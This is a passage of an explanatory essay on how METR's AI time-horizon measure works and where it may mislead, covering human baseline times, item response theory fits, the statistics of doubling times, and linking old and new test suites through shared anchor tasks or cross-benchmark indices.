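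Errors that all the tasks share do not average out, which is why ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 for a systematic error is so much larger. METR thinks its human times are probably longer than a professional who already knows the project would need.

### What counts as one long task

Even with unlimited money for baselines, it isn't obvious what a task lasting several weeks should look like. METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split into independent parts, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few facts isn't a long task either, because many people could divide up the text. METR's example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

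Cotra doubts that much longer tasks of this kind are common. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they affect one another constantly, so one person working alone is probably fastest. On a month-long project, such as building an online shop, several people can work on separate pieces at the same time, and writing down a plan for how the pieces fit together may even help.

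The human time for a month-long task could mean the hours one person would need or the days a team would need, and these can rank two projects differently. Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to use the calendar time of a large team as the better measure of intrinsic difficulty. A hard conjecture that takes one mathematician a year would still take a team most of a year, while a year of loosely connected programming would take less time because the team could divide the work.

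Measured horizons also depend on how precisely the tasks are described. By March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, AIs had written a web browser and a C compiler. Both were imperfect, but they would take a person weeks or months to write. Cotra suggests that AIs already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks like these. METR's tasks leave more for the AI to work out, so its suite gives shorter horizons for the same AIs.

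### METR's new suite

Cotra expected METR to struggle to write tasks that could measure AIs through the end of 2026. The title of METR's 20 November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, partly fits this expectation, describing AI capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Besides its much longer tasks, TH2 has more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

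Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with roughly four months for the original chart in recent years. In March, Cotra forecast that the horizon would pass a hundred hours by the end of the year. The best AIs can now do tasks that take people a work week, which is well short of a hundred hours, but the forecast was for software tasks like those in the old suite, and TH2 has a different mix.

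METR has raised the ceiling mainly by estimating human times. Faisal notes that most of the times in the new suite are estimates, a limitation that METR's report acknowledges. Estimating is understandable, since a single baseline for a forty-hour task takes a professional a week and may end in failure. But it extends the weakness of TH1.1's longest tasks to most of the suite.

Random errors in the estimates do limited damage to a trend, but a shared tendency to overrate longer tasks would make it too steep. Over two years, the difference between a doubling time of 4 months and one of 3.6 amounts to only two thirds of a doubling, or a factor of 1.6. If METR's staff overrated week-long tasks by that much relative to shorter ones, the apparent speed-up would disappear. By comparison, a typical single estimate in Barry's data is off by a factor of almost three.

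Growth is very fast under both estimates, eightfold a year in one and tenfold in the other, and no plausible error is large enough for the true trend to be stagnation. But the new suite gives only weak evidence that progress has sped up since the original chart.

For some of the new work, METR doesn't rely on task length. It asked AIs to design evaluations that its own researchers could use, and its staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They seem to be improving at the design task, where every AI was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". But METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast AIs will improve at them.

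These results bear on the top of the scale because longer tasks more often require judgement. Code can check whether a program of a few hundred lines passes its tests, but a week of research rarely produces anything so easy to score. If METR fills the upper range with long tasks that a computer can grade, the horizon there will measure a narrower and probably easier kind of work than most people do in a week. METR had already found that AIs do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people assess the work as a whole.

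Internal data from two AI companies also suggest that AIs do less well on real work than METR's results imply. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its AIs do less well on tasks its employees give them than on the checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also relays calculations by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

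METR's human times are for newcomers, who took many times as long as the maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. If the companies' figures reflect how long their own staff would take, a good part of these large gaps could come from the staff's greater familiarity with the work, as well as from the difficulty of judgement.

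## Whether each doubling stands for an equal gain in ability

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so the step from a one-minute horizon to a two-minute horizon is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Equal steps in the logarithm of human time might not be equal steps in ability, even if METR had measured every horizon exactly.

### Scales and outside units

On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to multiply and divide its values. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, illustrates the difference with temperature. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same rise as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, "twice as hot" does make sense. Minutes are a ratio scale for duration, since 120 minutes is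 twice as long as 60.

A ratio scale for one quantity may not even be an interval scale for another. In Lewis's example, running speed has a true zero and faster footballers tend to be better, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Similarly, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AIs, but their difficulty may rise quickly over some ranges of length and slowly over others.

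A reader of the chart needs what Nguyen and Fithian call comparability, which means that equal differences between AIs have the same meaning everywhere on the scale. Comparability depends on a more basic property, predictiveness, which means that human time predicts how hard a task is for AIs.

Educators have dealt with similar problems in the Lexile Framework, which rates both texts and readers in units called lexiles. A formula calculates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and the rarity of its words. A reader's rating equals the rating of texts they can read with 75% comprehension. *Assessing the Lexile Framework* (White and Clement, 2001) reports that the developers set first-grade reading books at 200 lexiles and twelfth-grade texts at 1,200, which fixes the size of the unit. The time horizon has much the same structure, but it uses human time instead of the formula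 and 50% success instead of 75% comprehension.

*One Fish, Two Fish*, an article in favour of the framework, describes the Lexile scale as an interval scale whose units "work just like the inches". It argues that the formula's ratings agree with the difficulties researchers obtain from pupils' answers to real test questions. The claim of equal intervals therefore rests on a check against item response theory, and anyone can run the same kind of check on human time.

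White and Clement report that five experts who reviewed the framework for the US Department of Education thought well of it overall but had several concerns. Many words in the middle of the range are about equally common, so the formula does not distinguish well between texts of middling difficulty. The error in a rating could approach a whole school grade. The formula also works only for continuous prose, which excludes the forms and timetables that make up much of adults' everyday reading. The time horizon is similarly weak in the middle of its range and limited in the material it suits.

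### A flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

METR's success curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They began with the version of the curve in which all AIs share one slope, and replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f whose shape comes from the data:

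log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

Here α is the AI's ability, β is the shared slope, and f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that never decreases. The same f converts human time to AI difficulty for every AI. If f were a straight line, the equation would be the ordinary shared-slope curve.

They call this Model 1. Their Model 2 also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It replaces f(log t) in the equation with a difficulty θ for each task:

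θ = f(log t) + (family effect) + (task effect)

The family effect is the same for all tasks in a family, so if a whole family is unusually hard for its length, the model can explain this with one shared effect instead of a separate one for each task. The task effect covers whatever remains. Statisticians call this an explanatory IRT model because it uses known features of the tasks to explain difficulties that ordinary IRT would only estimate. Model 2 also accounts for how an AI's repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian get a success curve from the model by averaging over the range of difficulties they expect among new tasks of each length.

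Nguyen and Fithian compared both models with the shared-slope curve by five-fold cross-validation over task families, as they had done when comparing that curve with METR's standard fit. The twelve accuracy measures combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the rules score the predicted probabilities at all task lengths, and the other two score the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 50% horizon, the penalty is 0.5 for either a failure on a task shorter than the horizon or a success on a longer one. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. In practice, they average over nearby percentages to reduce noise. Both new models scored better than the shared-slope curve on all twelve measures.

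The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, AIs find the half-hour tasks in METR's suite only slightly harder than the two-minute ones. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast in the flat stretch as elsewhere (the true fraction may be different), then with the slope of 0.84 from Barry's shared-slope fit, an AI that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon raises its success rate on three-minute tasks from 50% to 60%. An AI that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours raises its success rate on half-hour tasks from 50% to 87%.

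The flat stretch also makes horizons within it hard to measure. An analyst converts ability into a horizon by inverting f, going from difficulty to minutes, so where f is flat, a small change in ability becomes a large change in minutes. In the example, an error in ability that would lengthen a horizon by 10% elsewhere would lengthen it by about 60% in the flat stretch.

It is unclear why the stretch is flat. Part of the reason may be that baseliners spent much of their time on reading and other overhead in tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. If so, the human times for these tasks partly measure things that have little to do with difficulty.

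Much of the improvement over the shared-slope curve comes from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, all three curves nearly coincide. When Nguyen and Fithian look at AIs one at a time, most of the confidence intervals for the improvement include zero, so the evidence for the bend comes from pooling the AIs. That evidence is still fairly good, because the new models do better on every measure Nguyen and Fithian use.

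Nguyen and Fithian also leave several questions about validity aside by assuming that METR's tasks represent the work people care about, that one number is enough to describe an AI's ability, and that human time is well measured and means the same thing for every task. The last assumption is doubtful at both ends of the range, because reading takes up a large share of the SWAA times at the short end and most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If METR has misjudged the lengths of long tasks, f could look straight in the data when it is actually curved.

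### What the published horizons measure

If difficulty does not rise in a straight line, METR's published horizons, which assume that it does, should be wrong in some way. To find out how, Nguyen and Fithian took the AIs' abilities from Model 2 and converted them to minutes without using f at all:

minutes = 2^(u + vα)

Nguyen and Fithian chose the constants u and v to bring the results as close as possible to METR's horizons. The results matched almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and were visibly closer to METR's horizons than Model 2's own horizons were. They call α the Rasch ability, after the statistician Georg Rasch, whose version of IRT gives all items the same slope.

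An AI's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, and f is flat over only about four of the suite's seventeen doublings, so a straight-line fit gives nearly the same abilities as a fit with a bend. The two fits differ when they convert ability into minutes, especially inside the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the agreement on abilities was not guaranteed and would not have held if f had been less straight.

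METR's published figure thus seems to be an ability score in minutes, and only approximately the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if f is nonlinear, nobody should call the figure a time horizon, although it may still be a good measure of ability.

In a Rasch model, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Because METR's published horizons follow Rasch ability closely, a doubling stands for about the same change in odds anywhere on the chart. The more accurate horizons from Model 2 lack this property, because an AI can cross the flat stretch with little improvement in ability. The doublings on METR's chart are therefore more equal than they would be if its minutes were accurate.

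The agreement is loose enough to matter for individual AIs. If the horizons have a standard deviation of about four doublings, an R² of 0.996 still leaves a typical discrepancy of a quarter of a doubling, or 19%.

The equal steps also depend on assumptions about the tasks. Lewis points out that if some tasks separate strong from weak AIs more sharply than others, the same gain in ability changes the odds by different factors on different tasks. The equal steps depend on the choice of the logistic function too, because another S-shaped curve may fit about equally well and imply steps of different sizes. Sometimes the data show which curve fits better. Chess ratings originally used a normal curve, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than it predicted, so the rating system switched to the logistic.

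Even if all these assumptions hold, Rasch ability is only the ability to pass tasks like METR's. Lewis calls such a scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing", since most people want to know how capable an AI is in general, and its general capability could rise faster or slower than its log-odds of success on a test.

An outside unit has one advantage over pure IRT. Suppose each AI passed every task up to some difficulty and failed every harder one. IRT could then rank the AIs but not measure how far apart they were. With human times, METR could still place each AI between two task lengths.

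### Steady scores and exponential horizons

Some critics argue that the exponential growth on METR's chart comes from how METR built the test. *How to game the METR plot*, by the LessWrong user shash42, contains an early version of this argument, and Lewis develops it further.

The argument starts from the spread of task lengths. METR's tasks are distributed roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about as many per doubling among short tasks as among long ones. AIs also find longer tasks harder fairly consistently. If an AI passed every task shorter than its horizon and failed every longer one, its overall score would be enough to find the horizon:

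log h = log a + s(log b − log a)

Here s is the share of tasks the AI passes, and a and b are the lengths of the shortest and longest tasks. TH1.1 spans 16.7 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon should require a score increase of about 6 percentage points, which is the figure Lewis finds in METR's results.

The last premise is that AIs' scores have risen steadily. Lewis finds that they rose along a roughly straight line until about 2024 and have followed a steeper one since. If a score rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. shash42 recovered the trend using only AIs' overall scores and one fixed slope, without considering which tasks each AI had passed. According to the critique, the trend therefore follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve.

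That conclusion is too strong. A METR researcher replaced the logistic with a cruder curve and still got exponential growth, as did a commenter who used local regression. The choice of curve also can't make scores rise steadily over time, because if AIs had stopped improving for a year, their horizons would have stopped growing too.

The even spread of task lengths does not create the exponential growth in horizons either, though it does make the scores rise steadily. Suppose METR had instead spread its task lengths evenly in minutes, from zero to 30 hours, and each AI again passed everything up to its horizon. AIs with horizons of one, two and four hours would score about 3%, 7% and 13%. Their scores would grow exponentially, but their horizons would be the same, because a horizon depends on the human times of the tasks an AI can pass.

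Kwa makes a similar argument in the discussion of shash42's critique. METR built the suite to cover a wide range, and Kwa says that spanning many orders of magnitude matters more than an exactly logarithmic spread. Kwa sees METR's main empirical finding as the fall in success along a logistic curve as human time increases, which isn't true of every kind of task.

Lewis has a better objection, which is about the unit. Horizons may really grow exponentially while ability grows steadily, because the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty. In suitable units,

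log(human time) = (task difficulty) − (person's ability)

Research on test-taking gives some support to the idea that each doubling stands for an equal gain in ability. The times people take to answer questions roughly follow a lognormal distribution, and a less able person tends to need a constant multiple of a more able person's time. If an AI can do tasks up to its own level of ability, the logarithm of its horizon equals its ability minus that of the baseliners, so each equal gain in ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

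Lewis also shows that treating minutes as proportional to ability has strange implications. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to minutes, this single update would have added more ability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. Lewis acknowledges that measurements near the top of the range are very uncertain. But the same problem occurs anywhere on an exponential curve, because each doubling adds as many minutes as all earlier progress combined.

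This is a good reason not to describe an AI with twice the horizon as twice as capable, and Kwa doesn't do so. In the same discussion, Kwa suggests that a task at one level of complexity consists of several tasks from the level below. A trip for groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each task has three such parts, human time triples with every level, which is the exponential relation that Lewis proposes.

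Kwa also expects a doubling of the horizon to have a fairly modest effect on people's work. Someone using the better AI has to step in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because the AI has written more code and fails in more complicated ways. Kwa would not be surprised if a doubling made work on long tasks only about 1.2 times as fast. At that rate, five doublings would lengthen the horizon 32-fold but make the work about 2.5 times as fast. METR likewise warns in its January 2026 list of limitations that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

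Lewis and Kwa both have reasons to think that the logarithm of human time tracks ability more closely than human time itself, but Lewis doubts that it does so closely enough to show whether progress has sped up. An HCAST task usually requires many correct steps in a row, so it may separate AIs more sharply than a SWAA task does. With 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises the rate for the whole task from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement would then seem to accelerate as AIs moved from SWAA to HCAST. Lewis suspects that this explains some of the faster progress since 2024.

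The timing does not fit closely, because GPT-3.5 had already passed 95% of SWAA in 2022. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis cannot settle the question, because it assumes all tasks separate stronger AIs from weaker ones equally sharply. Testing Lewis's idea would require a version of their model with a separate slope for each set of tasks.

### Where length predicts little

Comparing doublings only makes sense if longer tasks are harder for AIs. This is clearly true of METR's software tasks as a whole, but not everywhere. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, from school mathematics to self-driving. They excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for most AIs, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's own tasks, the average slope implies a rise of about 80%.

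Questions about videos did not meet this standard. On the benchmark Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolated from these scores, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. To test whether long stretches of irrelevant footage were hiding the effect of length, Kwa and Cheng ran GPT-4o mini on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed to answer each one. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3.

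They suspect that length matters so little because a longer video does not require more reasoning steps. A question may refer to several moments in a video, but the number of moments need not grow with the video's length.

These results are weaker evidence against human time as a predictor of AI success than they may seem, because a video's length isn't the time a person needs to answer a question about it. Someone who can skip through an hour-long video may find the answer in a minute. Kwa and Cheng could not find timings of people doing these tasks, and they note that human time might predict AI success better than video length does.

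Price is another poor substitute. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to the price of a job, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the reason was still unclear.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using workers' own reports of how long tasks take. They drew more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, had 41 AIs attempt written examples of them, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people experienced in the work. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. Most of the tasks take people between one and ten hours.

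Overall, the AIs succeeded 60% of the time, and length made little difference. Making a task ten times as long divided the odds of success by 1.3, and the effect of length was not statistically significant in 11 of the 22 groups of occupations. Mertens and colleagues found that the same increase in length divides the odds by 2.9 in METR's data. Individual AIs in METR's first paper have even steeper curves, so the 2.9 probably reflects the pooling of AIs with very different abilities.

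Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's suite includes tasks that take only a few seconds, but removing the shortest ones barely changed its slope. Inaccurate time reports would flatten the curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference, and they consider that implausible.

They think the kind of task matters more. METR's longer tasks require an AI to carry out many steps with software tools, whereas the survey's tasks came with all the information the AI needed and required an answer of at most 700 words. If a worker would normally spend hours gathering that information, the reported time may include work that the AI never had to do. The difference can't simply be between programming and other occupations, because computing and mathematical tasks in the survey had almost as flat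 a curve as the rest.

A flat curve makes doubling times very hard to interpret. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the best AIs' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70%. The slope determines how much this lengthens the horizon. With the survey's slope, the length of task that an AI completes 60% of the time grows 43-fold. With the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues found in METR's data, the same improvement would lengthen it only 2.6-fold.

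The survey's doubling time is therefore very short, at 2.7 months. With the steeper slope and the same yearly improvement in the odds of success, it would be about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues note that if a curve is almost flat, even a negligible improvement produces an extremely short doubling time. For this reason they prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year across tasks from five minutes to 24 hours.

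## Shared tasks that join an old scale to a new one

A success rate on tasks of one length avoids the problem with flat curves, but it can't measure progress from GPT-2 to the present. GPT-2 would fail every week-long project, and an AI that can finish one gets nearly every two-second question right. Since no AI gives useful results at both ends, a scale this long has to be a chain of overlapping tests, each suited to a few generations of AIs. The scale's accuracy depends on how well the tests are linked, as well as on the tests themselves.

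### How schools connect their tests

Schools have the same problem if they want to measure how much pupils learn between the ages of seven and fourteen, because no single mathematics test is useful at both ages. The usual solution is vertical scaling, which puts the tests for successive grades on one scale. In a common-item design, the tests for neighbouring grades share some questions, called anchor items (or anchor tasks, in the case of AIs). If fifth-graders do better than fourth-graders on the shared questions, the difference shows how far apart the two groups are.

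Item response theory needs anchors because the scale of any single analysis is arbitrary. A pupil's chance of success depends only on the slope and on the gap between the pupil's ability η and the question's difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving the tested group an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so fourth-graders and fifth-graders each get their own zero and their own unit. A straight-line conversion connects the two:

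η(old) = A × η(new) + B

Mean-sigma linking calculates A and B from the anchors' difficulties in the two analyses. A is the standard deviation of those difficulties on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one. B is their mean on the old scale minus A times their mean on the new one.

Suppose two tests share five questions. The last column shows what happens if the answer to the hardest one leaks before the second test.

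| Shared question | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | New scale, with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the leak, the standard deviations are 0.566 and 0.707, so A is 0.8. The means are 1.0 and −0.5, so B is 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.4. A pupil with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale scores 2.2 on the old one. With the leak, A becomes 1.11 and B becomes 1.78, and the same pupil scores 2.89.

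The error is smallest near the middle of the anchors. A pupil at −0.5 on the new scale is converted to 1.2 instead of 1.0, while a pupil at 3.0, well above every anchor, is converted to 5.1 instead of 3.8. This is why anchors should cover most of the range and not cluster at one difficulty. Dropping the fifth question would restore the correct conversion exactly, and testing organisations look for anchors whose difficulty has changed relative to the others.

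Characteristic-curve linking uses more of the data. For each level of ability, the analyst adds up the chances of success on all the anchors to get an expected score, then picks the A and B that bring the expected scores from the two analyses as close together as possible. This method takes the slopes into account. A badly estimated difficulty also matters less when the anchor is very easy or very hard, because the error hardly changes the expected score.

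A link also needs enough anchors. If the difference between an anchor's old and new difficulties is typically off from the true difference by one unit, the average over five anchors will be off by about 0.45 units, and the average over twenty by about 0.22. A common rule of thumb is that anchors should make up at least a fifth of a test.

Errors add up along a chain. Four tests joined by three links could cover the sixteen doublings between GPT-2's horizon and a work week. If each link is typically off by 0.3 of a doubling and the errors are independent, the two ends are typically off by 0.3 × √3, or about half a doubling, relative to each other. If the errors all go in the same direction, the total is 0.9 of a doubling, almost a factor of two. Errors in A multiply instead. If each link stretches the scale by 5%, distances on the fourth test are 16% too large compared with those on the first,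 and steady progress seems to speed up.

The anchors must also keep the same difficulty, which can change even when their wording doesn't. Such scale drift affected the 1986 results of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running survey of what US pupils know. The results appeared to show a steep fall in reading since 1984 among pupils aged 9 and 17. Many of the questions were the same, but the organisers had changed the booklets around them, including the order of the questions and the time allowed. In 1988, the Educational Testing Service, which ran the survey, gave the old and new versions to comparable groups of pupils and found that the change of booklets explained much of the apparent fall.

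### Human time instead of anchors

In principle, METR's method should not need shared tasks, because anyone can place a new task on the scale by timing people on it. A new suite could replace every old task and still give horizons on the same scale of minutes.

Human times are an advantage where anchors would be hard to find, as between SWAA and HCAST. The two sets share no tasks, so a statistical link would have to rely on AIs with informative results on both. None of the early AIs qualifies, because GPT-3 passed no HCAST tasks, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passed nearly all of SWAA. Without human times, METR could say that HCAST is harder than SWAA but not by how much.

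Human time measures a task's length, but the chart is about what AIs can do. To compare horizons from two suites, METR needs tasks of the same length to be about equally hard for AIs in both. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that newly written, longer tasks will follow the same roughly straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and AI difficulty. They point out that the relation could become unusually flat or steep past 30 hours, and that checks on METR's straight-line fit would not reveal this.

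The method of timing people must also stay the same. In METR's January 2026 list of limitations, Kwa estimates that different reasonable conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Using the arithmetic mean of the baselines instead of the geometric mean would alone raise task lengths by about 25%. Kwa says that consistency mattered most. Changing the convention between suites would create a false step of about a third of a doubling where they join, though it would not distort comparisons within either suite.

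### The move from TH1 to TH1.1

METR tried the method when it updated its task suite from TH1 to TH1.1, dropping 15 tasks and adding 73. The 155 shared tasks make up 68% of the new suite, which is more than enough by the rule of thumb for school tests.

The old and new suites overlap less on the tasks that are useful for measuring a recent AI. Such an AI passes practically all of SWAA, which leaves HCAST and RE-Bench as the useful part of the suite. If all 66 SWAA tasks and the five remaining RE-Bench tasks carried over, every added task belongs to HCAST, and 73 of the 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1 are new. Only a little more than half of the useful tasks are therefore old. The new tasks are also more varied than one would expect from their number. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that the number of task families rose from 50 to 79, and METR's weighting gives a task from a small family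 more influence than one from a large family.

The TH1 and TH1.1 results for Claude Opus 4.5 agree well, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes respectively, an increase of 11%. In March, METR corrected its fitting penalty, which lowered the TH1.1 figure to 4 hours 53 minutes. These changes are negligible compared with the 95% interval, which runs from under two hours to over twenty.

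The estimated speed of progress changed more.

| AIs included | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | From 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | From 10-fold to 17-fold |

Both doubling times fell by about a fifth. By comparison, ErnestScribbler found that each change in the treatment of human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%. The choice of tasks in the suite seems to affect the trend more than the accuracy of METR's timings.

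The difference of a fifth in doubling time accumulates. Between the start of 2024 and the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling time of 109 days gives 6.4 doublings and one of 89 days gives 7.8. The new suite therefore widened the gap between the AIs at the two ends of this period by 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.7. The 11% rise for Opus 4.5 accounts for only a tenth of those 1.4 doublings, so most of the widening must come from changes for other AIs.

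METR explains the shorter doubling time by saying that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution than the old ones. This is plausible, but a difference that changes every AI's horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged. The new tasks shorten it only if they raise strong AIs' horizons relative to weak AIs', for example because the short tasks are hard for their length or the long ones are easy for theirs.

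A lower slope on TH1.1 could also explain the fall from 109 days to 89. The difference between two AIs' log horizons is roughly the difference in their log odds of success divided by the slope, so if the odds had improved at the same rate on both suites, an 18% lower slope would be enough. The fits in *Within-task hazards* show some sign of this, with a slope above 1 for 15 of 32 AIs on TH1 but for only one of 20 on TH1.1. However, the two groups contain different AIs, and the strongest ones get flat curves partly because the suite has so few long tasks, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, length predicts success somewhat less sharply in TH1.1, and part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks.

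METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which raises the same question as the reading booklets did. Only 1,707 of the 24,008 runs in the TH1.1 data also appear in the TH1 data, so most of the results are new even on the shared tasks. An AI's horizon could move because of the new tasks, the new software or luck. Comparing the same AI's success on the 155 shared tasks before and after the change would separate the effect of the new tasks from the other two. A broadly similar comparison, quoted in *Within-task hazards*, is reassuring. Merlet Echavarría analyzed the task length at which an AI has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon on TH1 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1, so AIs were about equally consistent on both.

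### Linking tests through the AIs

Researchers can also build a long scale without human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 benchmarks on one scale by using the AIs that had taken several of them. These AIs link the benchmarks as shared questions link tests in schools. If an AI scores 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and with enough such comparisons a computer can estimate every benchmark's difficulty and every AI's capability together. The research group Epoch AI applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, with regularly updated data and different units.

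The equation is close to that of item response theory, except that it predicts a whole benchmark score instead of a single pass or fail:

score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. An AI whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 1,324 scores from 179 AIs, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of AI and benchmark. To keep enough overlap, they left out any AI with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

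AIs have some advantages over pupils as a link. A released AI doesn't learn between one test and the next, and researchers can run it on any number of benchmarks while its developer still offers it. But Ho and colleagues took some scores from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different AIs. Specialised AIs can also distort a link. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Claude AIs tended to do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If mostly Claude AIs had connected SWE-bench to the other benchmarks, SWE-bench would look easier than it is.

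The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which means little by itself. To make the numbers easier to interpret, they fitted a conversion to METR's horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of capability. This conversion accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median was 62% among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

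| AI | Capability | Horizon from the conversion | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Some agreement is built in, because Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to about 60% of the AIs in METR's data. Still, their capability scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which the fitting did not guarantee, since the scores contain no human times.

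The two scales also show a similar acceleration in recent progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best AIs grew by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, a 1.95-fold speed-up. On METR's scale, the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up. This makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the whole acceleration. The evidence is moderate because Ho and colleagues' method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

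At the top of the range, linking scales through AIs costs far less than timing people. Adding a benchmark of month-long projects would require no human baselines, only results from AIs that have also taken other benchmarks. The method would work even for problems that no person has solved. But few AIs do well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. Suppose GPT-5 scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty would be 4.6 with a slope of 2, and 3.6 with a slope of 4. That difference equals about 21 months of progress at the average rate of 0.55 units a year, and a handful of scores near zero can't show which slope is right.

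The bottom of the scale has the same weakness. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Only old, easy benchmarks can separate them, and recent AIs such as o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on those. The ends of the scale therefore connect only through AIs and benchmarks in the middle, and each step adds error. By contrast, the time a human takes on a two-second task does not depend on any other task, even if much of that time is spent reading.

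METR's unit is better for stating what an AI can do, while the index is better for extending a comparison to work that is impractical to time. But the index also depends on arbitrary choices. Because it uses average scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double that benchmark's influence without adding information.

### When an anchor stops working

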